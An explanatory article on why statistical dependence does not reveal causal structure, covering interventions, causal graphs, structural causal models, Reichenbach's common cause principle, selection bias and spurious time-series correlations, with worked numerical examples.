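# Why statistical dependence does not reveal causal structure, and when learned correlations fail under changed conditions

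## Dependence, causation and intervention

Correlation does not imply causation. Two quantities can vary together because one causes the other or because a third factor causes both, and the correlation alone does not show which. For example, the mercury in a barometer drops shortly before a storm, but pushing the mercury down would not bring on a storm, because falling air pressure causes both the drop and the storm.

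The subject belongs to statistics, the philosophy of science and, more recently, machine learning. Most machine-learning models learn statistical dependences from past data and use them to predict. Their predictions can be very good while the process that generates the data stays the same, but can go badly wrong when part of that process changes. Which changes lead to bad predictions depends on the causal relationships among the variables.

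### Statistical dependence

Let p(x) be the probability that a variable X has the value x, and p(x, y) the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y together. X and Y are independent if

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y)

for every pair of values. If the equation fails for even one pair, they are dependent. Put another way, X and Y are dependent if learning the value of one changes the probabilities of the other.

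The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes the barometer example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey; the numbers here are invented. Suppose the pressure falls on a given day with probability 0.3. If it falls, the barometer drops with probability 0.9; if it doesn't, the barometer still drops with probability 0.1, because the instrument is imperfect. A storm follows with probability 0.7 if the pressure fell and 0.1 if it didn't.

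The barometer then drops on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 of days, and storms come on 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28 of days. If the two were independent, they would occur together on 0.34 × 0.28 of days, or about 0.095. They occur together on 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.196 of days, roughly twice as many. So the probability of a storm is 0.196 / 0.34, or about 0.58, when the barometer drops and about 0.13 when it does not.

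Statistical dependence has no direction. If event C makes event E more probable, then E also makes C more probable. A storm raises the probability that the barometer dropped (from 0.2 without a storm to 0.7 with one), and a drop raises the probability of a storm. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a web shop, where learning that a customer bought a laptop reduces the uncertainty about whether she bought a laptop rucksack by exactly as much as learning about the rucksack reduces the uncertainty about the laptop.

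Strictly speaking, correlation is narrower than dependence. The usual measure, Pearson's coefficient, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relation between two variables follows a straight line. Independent variables always have a correlation of zero, but dependent variables can too. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X². X determines Y exactly, but Y falls as X goes from −1 to 0 and rises equally as X goes from 0 to 1, so the two halves cancel and the coefficient is zero. The variables are still dependent, because Y equals 1 two thirds of the time overall but never when X is 0.

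Broader measures include Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, which, as *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains, capture how well a steadily rising or falling curve describes the relation. They don't detect the dependence in a symmetric parabola, but distance correlation does. Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025) note in *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* that its value in the underlying distribution is zero only when the variables are independent. Much of the literature uses "correlation" to mean dependence of any shape, as in the phrase "spurious correlation".

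Dependence can also vanish once a third variable comes into view. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z)

for all values, where the bar means "given". Take only the days on which the pressure fell. The probability of a storm is 0.7 on those days, whether the barometer dropped or not. On the remaining days it is 0.1, again whatever the barometer did. Someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing further about storms from the instrument. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this screening off: holding the pressure fixed, in the sense of comparing only days with the same pressure, makes the barometer and the storm independent.

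### Setting a variable and observing it

None of these definitions mentions causes, and Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that the language of probability cannot express them. Even a fact as simple as "symptoms do not cause diseases" cannot be stated in it. One can write down the probability of a disease given a symptom, or of the symptom given the disease. But even the complete joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease, because that depends on what would happen if somebody changed something.

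Researchers in this field usually define causation by what happens when a variable is changed. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) adopts a definition in which X has a causal effect on Y if, for some values x and x′, setting X to x gives Y a different distribution from setting X to x′. Setting a variable from outside the system is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x). An intervention overrides whatever normally determines X and leaves all the other processes in the system unchanged.

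According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside the system in the right way, and it need not involve human action. A leak that drains a barometer's mercury regardless of the weather would count. Deliberate interventions are easier to trust, and the randomised trial is the standard one. In a drug trial, a coin flip decides who gets the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, as they normally would.

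Now force the barometer down by hand. The pressure still falls on 30% of days, because the hand on the instrument does nothing to the air:

p(storm | do(barometer drop)) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28

Compare the case in which someone merely sees the barometer drop. An observed drop is evidence that the pressure has fallen, and raises the probability of a fall from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79:

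p(storm | barometer drop) ≈ 0.79 × 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.1 ≈ 0.58

Both lines contain the same storm probabilities, 0.7 and 0.1, but weight them differently. The observer learns about the pressure from the barometer, while the person who forced the mercury down learns nothing about it and has to use the ordinary weight of 0.3. Holding the mercury up by force also gives a storm probability of 0.28, so by the definition above the barometer has no causal effect on storms. The pressure does have a causal effect, since forcing it to fall gives a storm probability of 0.7 and keeping it from falling gives 0.1.

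Causation, unlike dependence, generally has a direction. Air pressure affects a barometer's reading, but the reading doesn't affect the pressure. The exception is feedback, as when predator and prey numbers affect each other. Analysts usually handle such cases by treating this year's numbers and next year's as separate variables.

### Causal graphs

In 1921, the geneticist Sewall Wright was looking for a way to write down the direction of causation. Suppose a symptom y depends on the severity x of a disease and on other factors u, so that y = βx + u. Algebra lets us rearrange this equation as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease. Pearl recounts that Wright solved this by putting a diagram next to the equation, with arrows from causes to effects.

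In a causal graph, each variable is a point, each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Whether a cause is "direct" depends on which variables are in the graph, since adding an intermediate step turns one arrow into two. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than including it, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be weak or even zero.

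Two variables that connect only through a third can do so in three ways.

In a chain, X → Z → Y, X affects Y only through Z. X and Y are dependent, but Z screens them off, meaning that they are independent given Z. For example, unprotected sex leads to AIDS only through HIV infection, so among people who already have the virus, how they caught it should make no difference to their chance of developing the disease.

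In a fork, X ← Z → Y, Z is a common cause of X and Y, also known as a confounder. The barometer case is an example. As in a chain, X and Y are dependent and Z screens them off. Chains and forks therefore produce the same pattern of independences, which is part of why data alone often cannot distinguish one causal structure from another.

In a collider, X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent, but holding Z fixed can make them dependent. Pearl illustrates this with two coin tosses. Someone tosses both coins out of sight and truthfully reports that at least one came up tails. Three equally likely outcomes remain, so the first coin is tails with probability 2/3. If the second coin then turns out to be heads, the first is certainly tails. If the second is tails, the probability that the first is tails returns to 1/2. Given the report, the two results are dependent, although neither coin influenced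 the other and nothing influenced both.

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) gives a rule that extends these patterns to longer paths. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set. It also blocks a path that contains a collider, provided that neither the collider nor anything it influences, directly or indirectly, is in the set. If every path between X and Y is blocked, X and Y are called d-separated, and they are independent given that set in any distribution that fits the graph.

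### Structural causal models

A graph shows what influences what, but not how or how much. A structural causal model supplies the rest by giving each variable an equation of the form

X := f(direct causes of X, U)

where U is a noise term that stands for everything else that affects X. The sign := marks an assignment: the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and nobody may turn the equation around. Each such equation describes a mechanism, the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. One can also write a mechanism as a conditional probability, p(x | direct causes of X). The usual assumption is that the noise terms are independent of one another. If two of them weren't, some common cause would be missing from the model.

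When the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms. For the barometer that is

p(pressure) × p(barometer | pressure) × p(storm | pressure)

and the five probabilities at the start of the example are just these three factors written out.

Wang and colleagues work through a case with higher stakes, a job-training programme. Let L stand for a person's education and motivation, A for whether they enrol, and Y for how they later fare in employment:

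L := f₁(U₁)
A := f₂(L, U₂)
Y := f₃(L, A, U₃)

Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work anyway. A plain comparison of participants with everyone else therefore mixes up what the programme does with what sort of person signs up for it. To model an intervention, delete the second equation, write A := a in its place, and keep the other two. On the graph, this removes the arrow from L to A. The effect of the programme is then the difference between the average of Y with A set to 1 and the average with A set to 0. If L is on record, observational data are enough to calculate it:

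p(y | do(A = a)) = Σ p(l) p(y | a, l)

where the sum runs over the values l of L. It is the barometer calculation again, with ordinary population weights p(l) in place of the weights p(l | a) found among people who happened to enrol.

Keeping the other two equations is questionable because it assumes autonomy, or modularity, which means that replacing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that real systems don't always satisfy this assumption. A treatment may change how patients behave or report their symptoms, and the outcome equation that held when people chose for themselves may then no longer hold when someone else chooses for them. In job training, someone required to attend might get less out of the course than a volunteer with the same education and motivation. The mathematics doesn't guarantee autonomy, which is an assumption about the particular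 system being studied.

### Prediction, samples and distributions

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen show what this means for prediction with a toy example in which the activities of two genes, A and B, have the same strong positive correlation with a trait of an organism. Knocking out a gene sets its activity to zero. Knocking out gene A reduces the trait because gene A directly causes it, but knocking out gene B does not affect the trait because they only share a common cause. Nobody could have predicted which knock-out would matter from the two correlations alone.

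In an organism that nobody has tampered with, though, gene B predicts the trait as well as gene A does. Non-causal dependences can therefore be useful, and prediction can be accurate without knowledge of causes.

The standard way to state that nobody has tampered with anything is to assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Statistical learning theory's classical guarantees about how well a model will do on unseen cases assume that those cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Knocking out a gene breaks that assumption. A web shop also breaks it, in a small way, when it recommends a laptop to a customer who is looking at laptop rucksacks, because a recommendation is itself an intervention, as Schölkopf and colleagues observe. Purchases of the two items are correlated,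 but the customer is probably looking at rucksacks because she already owns a laptop.

A separate error is to mistake a chance pattern in the sample for dependence in the distribution. Two unrelated fair coins, each tossed five times, will match on every toss with probability 1/32. Among a thousand such pairs, about 31 will match perfectly, even though the coins in each pair are independent. More tosses would show that these matches were due to chance.

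More data do not help with the causal problem. Pearl claims that associations cannot establish a causal conclusion, even when the whole distribution is known exactly, and that some causal assumption always has to come from elsewhere. With a million more days of barometer readings and storm records, a forecaster could estimate the 0.58 to three decimal places, but the records alone would not show whether forcing the mercury down causes storms.

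## The principle that dependence has a causal explanation

The barometer records do not show what causes what, but drops and storms coincide about twice as often as they would if they were independent, so presumably one influences the other or something influences both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this reasoning into a principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes his informal version: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." When both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, people look for a blown fuse, because two bulbs are unlikely to burn out together by chance.

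In its usual modern form, the principle is that if A and B are dependent, then A causes B, B causes A, or A and B have a common cause that screens them off from each other. Reichenbach never quite wrote this. In *As Time Goes By*, Glymour credits the three-way wording to the philosopher Elliott Sober, as a reading of what Reichenbach intended. In *On Reichenbach's Principle of the Common Cause*, Spohn points out that Reichenbach was writing about simultaneous events. Since neither of two simultaneous events can cause the other, a common cause was the only option left.

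### Reichenbach's four conditions

Suppose that A and B occur together more often than independence would allow, so that p(A, B) > p(A) p(B). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), a common cause C occurs before both of them and has to meet four conditions:

p(A, B | C) = p(A | C) p(B | C)

p(A, B | not C) = p(A | not C) p(B | not C)

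p(A | C) > p(A | not C)

p(B | C) > p(B | not C)

The two equations express screening off, one for when C occurs and one for when it doesn't. The two inequalities mean that C makes each of its effects more probable.

Together the conditions entail that A and B are dependent, which is why C can explain the dependence. Write c for p(C), a and a′ for the probability of A with and without C, and b and b′ for the same probabilities of B. Then

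p(A) = ca + (1 − c)a′

p(B) = cb + (1 − c)b′

p(A, B) = cab + (1 − c)a′b′

The last line uses the two screening-off equations. Multiplying out p(A) p(B) and subtracting it from p(A, B) leaves

p(A, B) − p(A) p(B) = c(1 − c)(a − a′)(b − b′)

The inequalities make both brackets positive, and c(1 − c) is positive as long as C sometimes happens and sometimes doesn't. So the difference is positive.

The formula also covers other cases. If C makes both effects less probable, both brackets are negative, and A and B again occur together more often than if they were independent. If C raises one probability and lowers the other, they occur together less often than if they were independent. If C always happens, the difference is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* uses this last point against the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who presented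 the physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of atoms as an inference to a common cause. Atoms are always present, so their presence cannot make two events dependent.

The four conditions are at most necessary for being a common cause, since an event can meet all of them without being one. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó (1999), in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, observe that A itself meets them when substituted for C.

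### The theatre troupe

Reichenbach's best-known example concerns a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady are rarely too ill to perform, but they tend to be ill on the same nights, because they usually eat at the same restaurants and the food is occasionally bad. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after eating tainted food and 0.1 otherwise.

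Each actor is then ill on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 of nights, and both are ill on 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.073 of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on only 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289 of nights, so joint illness is about two and a half times as common as it would be under independence. The difference matches the formula above, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0441.

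Suppose both actors are ill tonight. The probability that they ate tainted food is 0.064 / 0.073, or about 0.88. On roughly one such night in eight, the food was fine and the two illnesses were a coincidence. The principle therefore supports inferring a cause from the general pattern, but it does not guarantee that the cause was at work on any particular night.

How safe the inference is for a single night depends on the probabilities. If the food were tainted on only 1% of nights, the illnesses would still be dependent, since both actors would be ill with probability 0.0163, compared with 0.0114 if the illnesses were independent. But when both actors were ill, the probability that the food was tainted would be only about 0.39. The inference is much safer for the lamps, because two bulbs almost never burn out independently at the same moment.

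The principle also applies only to dependence, which people easily confuse with resemblance. Many English words that begin with *f* have Spanish counterparts that begin with *p*, such as *fish* and *pez* or *father* and *padre*. Across word lists of the two languages, an *f* in the English word makes a *p* in the Spanish one more probable. The common cause is a consonant in Proto-Indo-European, from which both languages descend. The sounds don't have to be alike. Latin *du* corresponds to Armenian *erk*, as in *duo* and *erku* ("two"), and this is also evidence of common descent. Fish and chips resembles tempura, and both seem to go back to a thirteenth-century Moorish dish, but this is not an instance of the principle because there are no probabilities to compare.

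### Complete and incomplete common causes

*Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (Allen, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) divides the principle into two claims. The qualitative claim is that dependent variables have some causal connection. The quantitative claim is that if the connection consists only of common causes, the variables are independent given all of those causes. *On modifications of Reichenbach's principle of common cause* (Cavalcanti and Lal, 2013) makes a similar division and reviews proposals to give up one part or the other in response to quantum experiments that conflict with the whole principle.

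The restriction to common causes matters because two variables can share a common cause while one also influences the other. In the job-training example, motivation influences both enrolment and employment, and the course may also influence employment. If it does, enrolment and employment would remain dependent even with motivation held fixed, because of the course's effect.

Holding *all* the common causes fixed also matters. Frank Arntzenius, in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, imagines two unrelated commuters, Harry and Johnny, who normally take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Both dislike full trains and like dining cars, so either may wait for the next train if the 8 a.m. is full or has no dining car.

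Suppose the train is full half the time and, independently, lacks a dining car half the time. Each man waits with probability 0 if there is neither problem, 0.4 if there is one and 0.8 if there are both. When the train is full, each man waits with probability 0.6. If their choices were then independent, both would wait with probability 0.36, but the actual probability is 0.40, because the presence of a dining car still varies from day to day and affects both men. The dependence disappears only when crowding and the dining car are both held fixed.

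A coarse record of the common causes fails for much the same reason. Suppose somebody notes only whether anything was wrong with the train. On days when something was wrong, each man waits with probability 0.53, and both wait with probability 0.32 instead of the 0.28 that independence would give. The record does not distinguish days with one fault from days with two, and Harry's waiting is evidence that there were two.

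Reichenbach's original version, in which a single event C either happens or doesn't, is too narrow for most real cases. The general version replaces C with a set of variables, each of which can have many values, and requires the effects to be independent given every combination of those values. But it has no simple counterpart to the two inequalities, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, its conditions no longer strictly entail that the effects are dependent.

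Spohn argues that a common cause C must screen off its effects from one another because any dependence left after holding C fixed would itself need explaining. The search for causes would then have to continue until no dependence was left, and he calls what it ends with a total common cause. A total common cause need not guarantee its effects. In the example, tainted food is the total common cause of the actors' illnesses, even though one in five of those who eat it stays well.

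### A derivation from independent noise

Structural causal models provide an argument for the qualitative claim. Its premises are the three usual assumptions of such a model:

1. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own.
2. The causal graph has no loops.
3. The noise terms are jointly independent.

Suppose that neither of two variables, X and Y, influences the other, even indirectly, and that nothing influences both. X is a function of its direct causes and its own noise, and each of those causes is a function of its own direct causes and noise. Because there are no loops, we can keep replacing causes with their functions until only noise terms remain. X is then a function of its own noise and the noise of the variables that influence it, directly or indirectly. The same is true of Y.

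No noise term appears in both lists. If a shared term belonged to X, then X would be upstream of Y. If it belonged to Y, then Y would be upstream of X. If it belonged to some other variable, that variable would influence both. The assumptions rule out all three cases.

Write V for the noise terms behind X and W for those behind Y, so that X = g(V) and Y = h(W). Since V and W are independent,

p(x, y) = Σ p(v) p(w) = p(x) p(y)

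where the sum runs over all v with g(v) = x and all w with h(w) = y. So X and Y are independent. Turned around, this is the qualitative claim: if X and Y are dependent, then one of them influences the other or something influences both.

The noise terms must be jointly independent, because pairwise independence is not enough. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and a third is set to heads if they match and to tails if they don't. Any two of the three coins are independent, but the first two together determine the third. If X were a function of the first two and Y a function of the third, X and Y could be perfectly dependent without sharing a noise term.

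Allen and colleagues then derive the quantitative claim from the qualitative one. They assume that the world is deterministic, so that X = f(Z, U) and Y = g(Z, U′), where Z is all the common causes of X and Y, and U and U′ are everything else that affects X and Y respectively. Because Z includes every common cause, U and U′ have no causal connection, so by the qualitative claim they are independent. If U and U′ are also independent of Z, then when Z is fixed, X varies only with U and Y only with U′, so X and Y are independent given Z. In the troupe example, once the food is known to be bad, whether each of the two leads falls ill depends on that actor's own constitution.

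They also note a well-known converse, that whenever X and Y are independent given Z, some model exists in which Z is their complete common cause. That model may not be the true one, because other causal structures can produce the same independence.

### The causal Markov condition

Pearl and Thomas Verma proved a stronger result, the causal Markov condition, from the same three premises in 1991. Under this condition, every variable is independent, given its direct causes, of all other variables it does not influence directly or indirectly. The condition covers chains as well as common causes. It is equivalent to writing the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms, as in the barometer example, and to the rule that d-separated variables are independent.

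The common cause principle follows from it. If X and Y are dependent, they are not d-separated, so at least one path between them is open when nothing is held fixed. Such a path contains no collider, a variable where two arrowheads meet. Either all the arrows on the path point the same way, and one variable causes the other, or the path runs from X against the arrows to a third variable and then along the arrows to Y, which makes the third variable a common cause. Proving that the common causes jointly screen off X from Y takes more care, because a common cause on one path can be a collider on another.

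The Markov condition requires the graph to include every variable that directly causes two of the others, a requirement known as causal sufficiency. Suppose a graph contains only the two actors' illnesses, with no arrow between them. The Markov condition would then imply that the illnesses are independent, which they aren't. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that independent noise already implies causal sufficiency, because a missing common cause would make the noise terms of two variables dependent.

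### Whether the derivation is circular

The derivation needs the noise terms to be independent once every common cause is in the graph. This does not follow from the easily accepted claim that a missing common cause makes them dependent. Arguing that they must be independent because nothing connects them any more assumes the common cause principle again, applied to the noise terms instead of to X and Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the Markov condition cannot justify the principle, because both depend on comparable assumptions about causation and probability.

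This objection seems correct, but the derivation still has some value. Anyone who accepts that unconnected background factors are independent must also accept the principle for everything those factors produce, including the quantitative claim, which is far from obvious. The dispute is then only about the background factors, and physics is relevant to that question.

The philosopher Paul Horwich suggested that such factors are independent because they are microscopic and microscopic conditions are chaotic. Arntzenius thinks this is nearly right. Whether a bad meal makes an actor ill depends on small details of that actor's body, and those details developed chaotically and in a different place from the other actor's. Chaos together with separation in space makes the microscopic details independent, and most dependences of interest are between things in different places.

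The principle does not hold for every pair of quantities. Suppose that, given C, A and B are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. We can also describe this system by the sum D = A + B and the difference E = A − B. If D is −2, then A and B are both −1, so E must be 0, whereas given only C, E is 0 half the time. D and E are therefore dependent given C, and nothing earlier screens them off except some extremely complicated microscopic state.

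A is half the sum of D and E, and B is half their difference, so the algebra gives no reason to call D and E the artificial pair. A defender of the principle has to find a reason elsewhere, such as that A and B describe separate objects. Arntzenius concludes that common cause principles are approximate and derivative, and that no fundamental law implies them. An approximate principle is still good enough for cases like the actors and restaurants.

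Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, instead defend the Markov condition by appealing to the concept of causation. They argue that if causes are things one can manipulate to change their effects, then people expect no spontaneous correlations, and violations of the condition would go against that expectation. The expectation could still be false, even if it is widely shared.

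The principle also has a practical defence. Allen and colleagues point out that without the qualitative claim, scientists could never regard two experiments as independent, or count one team's result as independent confirmation of another's. Randomised trials depend on it too. Nothing connects the coin flip to the patients, so researchers infer that the flip is statistically independent of everything about them. Someone who rejects the principle for noise terms must explain why it still holds for the coin flip. This does not prove the principle, but anyone who rejected it entirely would have to give up these inferences or justify them another way.

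### Common causes that exist only on paper

The principle may also be too easy to satisfy. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues proved that for any finite set of positively dependent pairs of events, one can add further events to the probability space so that every pair has a common cause meeting all four of Reichenbach's conditions.

The troupe shows how this works. Imagine that nobody has thought of the food, and that the records contain only the illnesses: 0.17 for each actor and 0.073 for both. Pick a probability of illness given C, the same for both actors. Any value will do from 0.073 / 0.17, or about 0.43, up to 1. The equations that earlier produced the dependence from C can then be solved for the remaining two numbers. Three of the infinitely many solutions are:

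| Probability of C | Probability of illness given C | Probability of illness without C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Before rounding, every row reproduces the recorded illnesses exactly. The middle row is the tainted food, but nothing in the records favours it over the others.

Such a C need not cause anything. For the bottom row, a stagehand could draw lots after each performance and write a C in the logbook with probability 0.987 if both actors were ill, 0.743 if only one was and 0.098 if neither was. (These figures follow the recipe in the proof, which splits each possible outcome into a part with C and a part without.) Over many nights, the entries will meet all four conditions: the illnesses are independent both on nights with a C and on nights without one, and each illness is more probable on nights with a C. Yet the stagehand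 makes the entry after the actors fall ill, and because they did.

So nobody can refute the bare principle by pointing to a dependence that has no common cause among the known events, because a defender can always reply that the cause is hidden. The theorem of Hofer-Szabó and colleagues removes one possible disproof by showing that a common cause is always mathematically possible. It does not show that such a cause exists, and they do not treat it as a proof of the principle. Arntzenius raises a related problem for deterministic worlds. If earlier conditions fix both A and B, then the combination of those conditions always screens them off from each other, however scattered and microscopic it is, and nobody would naturally call it a common cause.

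Defenders can require more of a common cause than the four conditions. It should occur before its effects and be a reasonably natural, localised event. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues show that adding requirements on the five probabilities used in the recipe (the probability of C, and the probabilities of A and B with and without C) will not help, so the additional conditions must concern something else. One option is to require a single event to account for several dependences at once. Hofer-Szabó reports that some sets of events cannot be enlarged to include a single event that accounts for the dependence in each of two given pairs.

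With requirements like these, the principle becomes a claim about the world that can be false. It fails for certain quantum measurements if one also requires that influences stay local and that the common cause is independent of the choice of what to measure. Outside such cases, Arntzenius finds it remarkable how often the stricter version holds: when fairly natural, localised quantities are dependent but don't cause each other, a fairly natural, localised earlier event almost always screens them off.

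Another answer is to treat the principle as advice. Spohn compares it to the old principle that every event has a cause, which some philosophers have regarded as encouragement to keep looking for causes rather than as a claim. Bas van Fraassen, a critic of the common cause principle, allows that it can serve as a tactical maxim, which scientists may rationally adopt or reject. Advice doesn't have to be falsifiable, as long as the explanations it leads to are falsifiable.

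Tainted food is such an explanation because it implies what would happen if the actors ate apart. Suppose they went to different restaurants, each of which independently served bad food on 10% of nights. Each actor would still be ill on 17% of nights, but both would be ill on the same night only 2.9% of the time, instead of 7.3%. The stagehand's logbook also meets Reichenbach's conditions, but altering it would not change how often anyone fell ill.

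## Dependences that neither causation nor a common cause explains

Philosophers and statisticians have proposed many cases in which two things are dependent although neither causes the other and no common cause explains the dependence. Some are common in ordinary data, while others involve a hypothetical factory or a pair of entangled particles. Most are weaker objections to the common cause principle than they first seem, but they reveal conditions that its usual wording leaves unstated.

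### Selection

Suppose that each applicant to a school has a talent for music (A) with probability 1/2 and, independently, a talent for sport (B) with probability 1/2. The school admits everyone who has at least one of the two. A quarter of applicants have both talents, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second, and the school turns away the rest. Two thirds of the admitted pupils are therefore musical, but the proportion depends on whether they are good at sport:

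p(A | B, admitted) = 1/2

p(A | not B, admitted) = 1

If a school admits only children who are musical or good at sport, a pupil who is bad at sport must be musical. The two talents are therefore dependent among pupils, although neither influences the other and nothing influences both. Admission is a collider, a common effect of the two talents, and anyone who works only from the school's records conditions on it, perhaps without noticing.

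If either of two unrelated diseases can put a person in hospital, the diseases may be dependent among hospital patients even though they are independent in the general population. The statistician Joseph Berkson described this effect, now called Berkson's paradox, in 1946 using hospital data.

Selection does not always have this effect. Among the admitted,

p(a, b | admitted) = p(a) p(b) p(admitted | a, b) / p(admitted)

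so the traits stay independent if the chance of admission is a product of one factor for A and another for B. If musical talent doubled an applicant's chances and sporting talent tripled them, whatever else the applicant could do, the school's pupils would show no dependence. The rule "at least one talent" is different, because musical talent makes all the difference to an applicant who is bad at sport and none to one who is good at it.

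Reichenbach also encountered this problem, and Glymour thinks he rediscovered it independently, decades after Sewall Wright described it in 1918. Reichenbach responded with a "No Fatalism" principle, according to which the effects of two events cannot explain why the events are associated. The principle does not rule out the school example, because admission affects which people are in the records, not what talents they have.

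The common cause principle is consistent with this example because it concerns the whole population of applicants, in which the two talents are independent. But that is not much use to a researcher who has only the school's records and may not know that there was an entrance rule. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) therefore changes the principle itself. Its first example is a mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter motor works.

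Suppose the battery and the starter are each faulty in 10% of all cars, independently. Then 19% of cars fail to start. Among these failed cars, one with a working starter certainly has a flat battery, while one with a broken starter has a flat battery only 10% of the time. The mechanic can still use an ordinary structural causal model if she replaces the independent noise terms behind the two parts with their joint distribution among failed cars. Charging the battery will then start about 47% of the cars in her garage (0.09 / 0.19), whereas a model of all cars would predict 90%.

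Selection violates the premise that noise terms are independent, because terms that are independent among all cars are dependent among the cars in the garage. Chen and colleagues generalize this substitution with an operation that takes a model with a selection step and returns an ordinary model of the selected group. In causal graphs that omit unmeasured variables, a double-headed arrow between X and Y conventionally stands for a hidden common cause, but they prove that it can also stand for hidden selection.

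The revised principle follows from the Markov property. If X and Y are dependent, the graph contains an arrow from X to Y, an arrow from Y to X, or a double-headed arrow, which may come from a common cause or from selection. So at least one of four things must be true: X causes Y, Y causes X, they have a common cause, or the data are subject to selection. The proof still assumes independent noise in the model of the unselected population, so it does not answer the objection that such derivations are circular. But it does show that anyone who accepts the three-way principle for whole populations must accept the four-way principle for samples.

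Selection, the fourth possibility, can change a practical conclusion. Chen and colleagues reconsider an analysis of Covid-19 patients from the 2020 outbreaks in China and Italy, in which age and country were dependent. The original analysis drew an arrow from country to age. But randomly assigning people to countries would not change their ages, and an arrow from age to country is no more plausible. Selection explains the dependence better. The two countries' living populations already differed in age, and the records covered only infected people, whose risk of infection may have depended on both age and country.

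If the causal diagram had an arrow from country to age, the effect of country on the death rate would be the difference between the two countries' death rates. If selection links country and age instead, we have to compare patients of the same age in the two countries and average the differences over a single age distribution, which generally gives a different answer.

### Trends over time

Records that cover a whole population can also mislead if they cover it over time. Yule (1926) asked why quantities that change over time often have high correlations "to which we cannot attach any physical significance whatever", and called these nonsense-correlations. He compared the proportion of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate, yearly from 1866 to 1911. The correlation coefficient is 0.95, according to *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014), a blog post about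 his paper. Both series fell over the period. The ordinary significance test would treat the 46 years as independent observations and find the correlation highly significant.

Perhaps modernisation lowered both church weddings and mortality, in which case there was a common cause after all. Sober chose an example that makes this reply less tempting. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, presumably each for its own reasons. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces the figures that Sober uses to illustrate the point:

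| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Each quantity is above its average in half of the years. If they were independent, both would be above average in a quarter of the years, but both are above average in half of them, because they are high in the same years. The correlation coefficient is 0.99.

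Sober argues in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001) that the common cause principle is false because any two causally independent quantities that keep increasing will be correlated. Adding more years of data would not remove the correlation, so it is not a fluke of the sample.

The usual defence is that these numbers do not estimate any single probability distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares sampling to drawing balls from an urn. The proportion of black balls drawn is a good guide to the proportion in the urn if each draw is independent of the last and the contents stay the same. Sea levels meet neither condition, because this year's level is close to last year's and the whole series drifts upwards. Statisticians call such a series non-stationary, meaning that its distribution changes with time.

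The economist Kevin Hoover uses this defence to argue that Sober's case is not a counterexample at all. As San Pedro reports, Hoover distinguishes an association, which is a feature of a sample, from a correlation, which is a feature of the probability model behind it. Sober's figures show an association, but nobody has supplied a single probability model in which it becomes a correlation.

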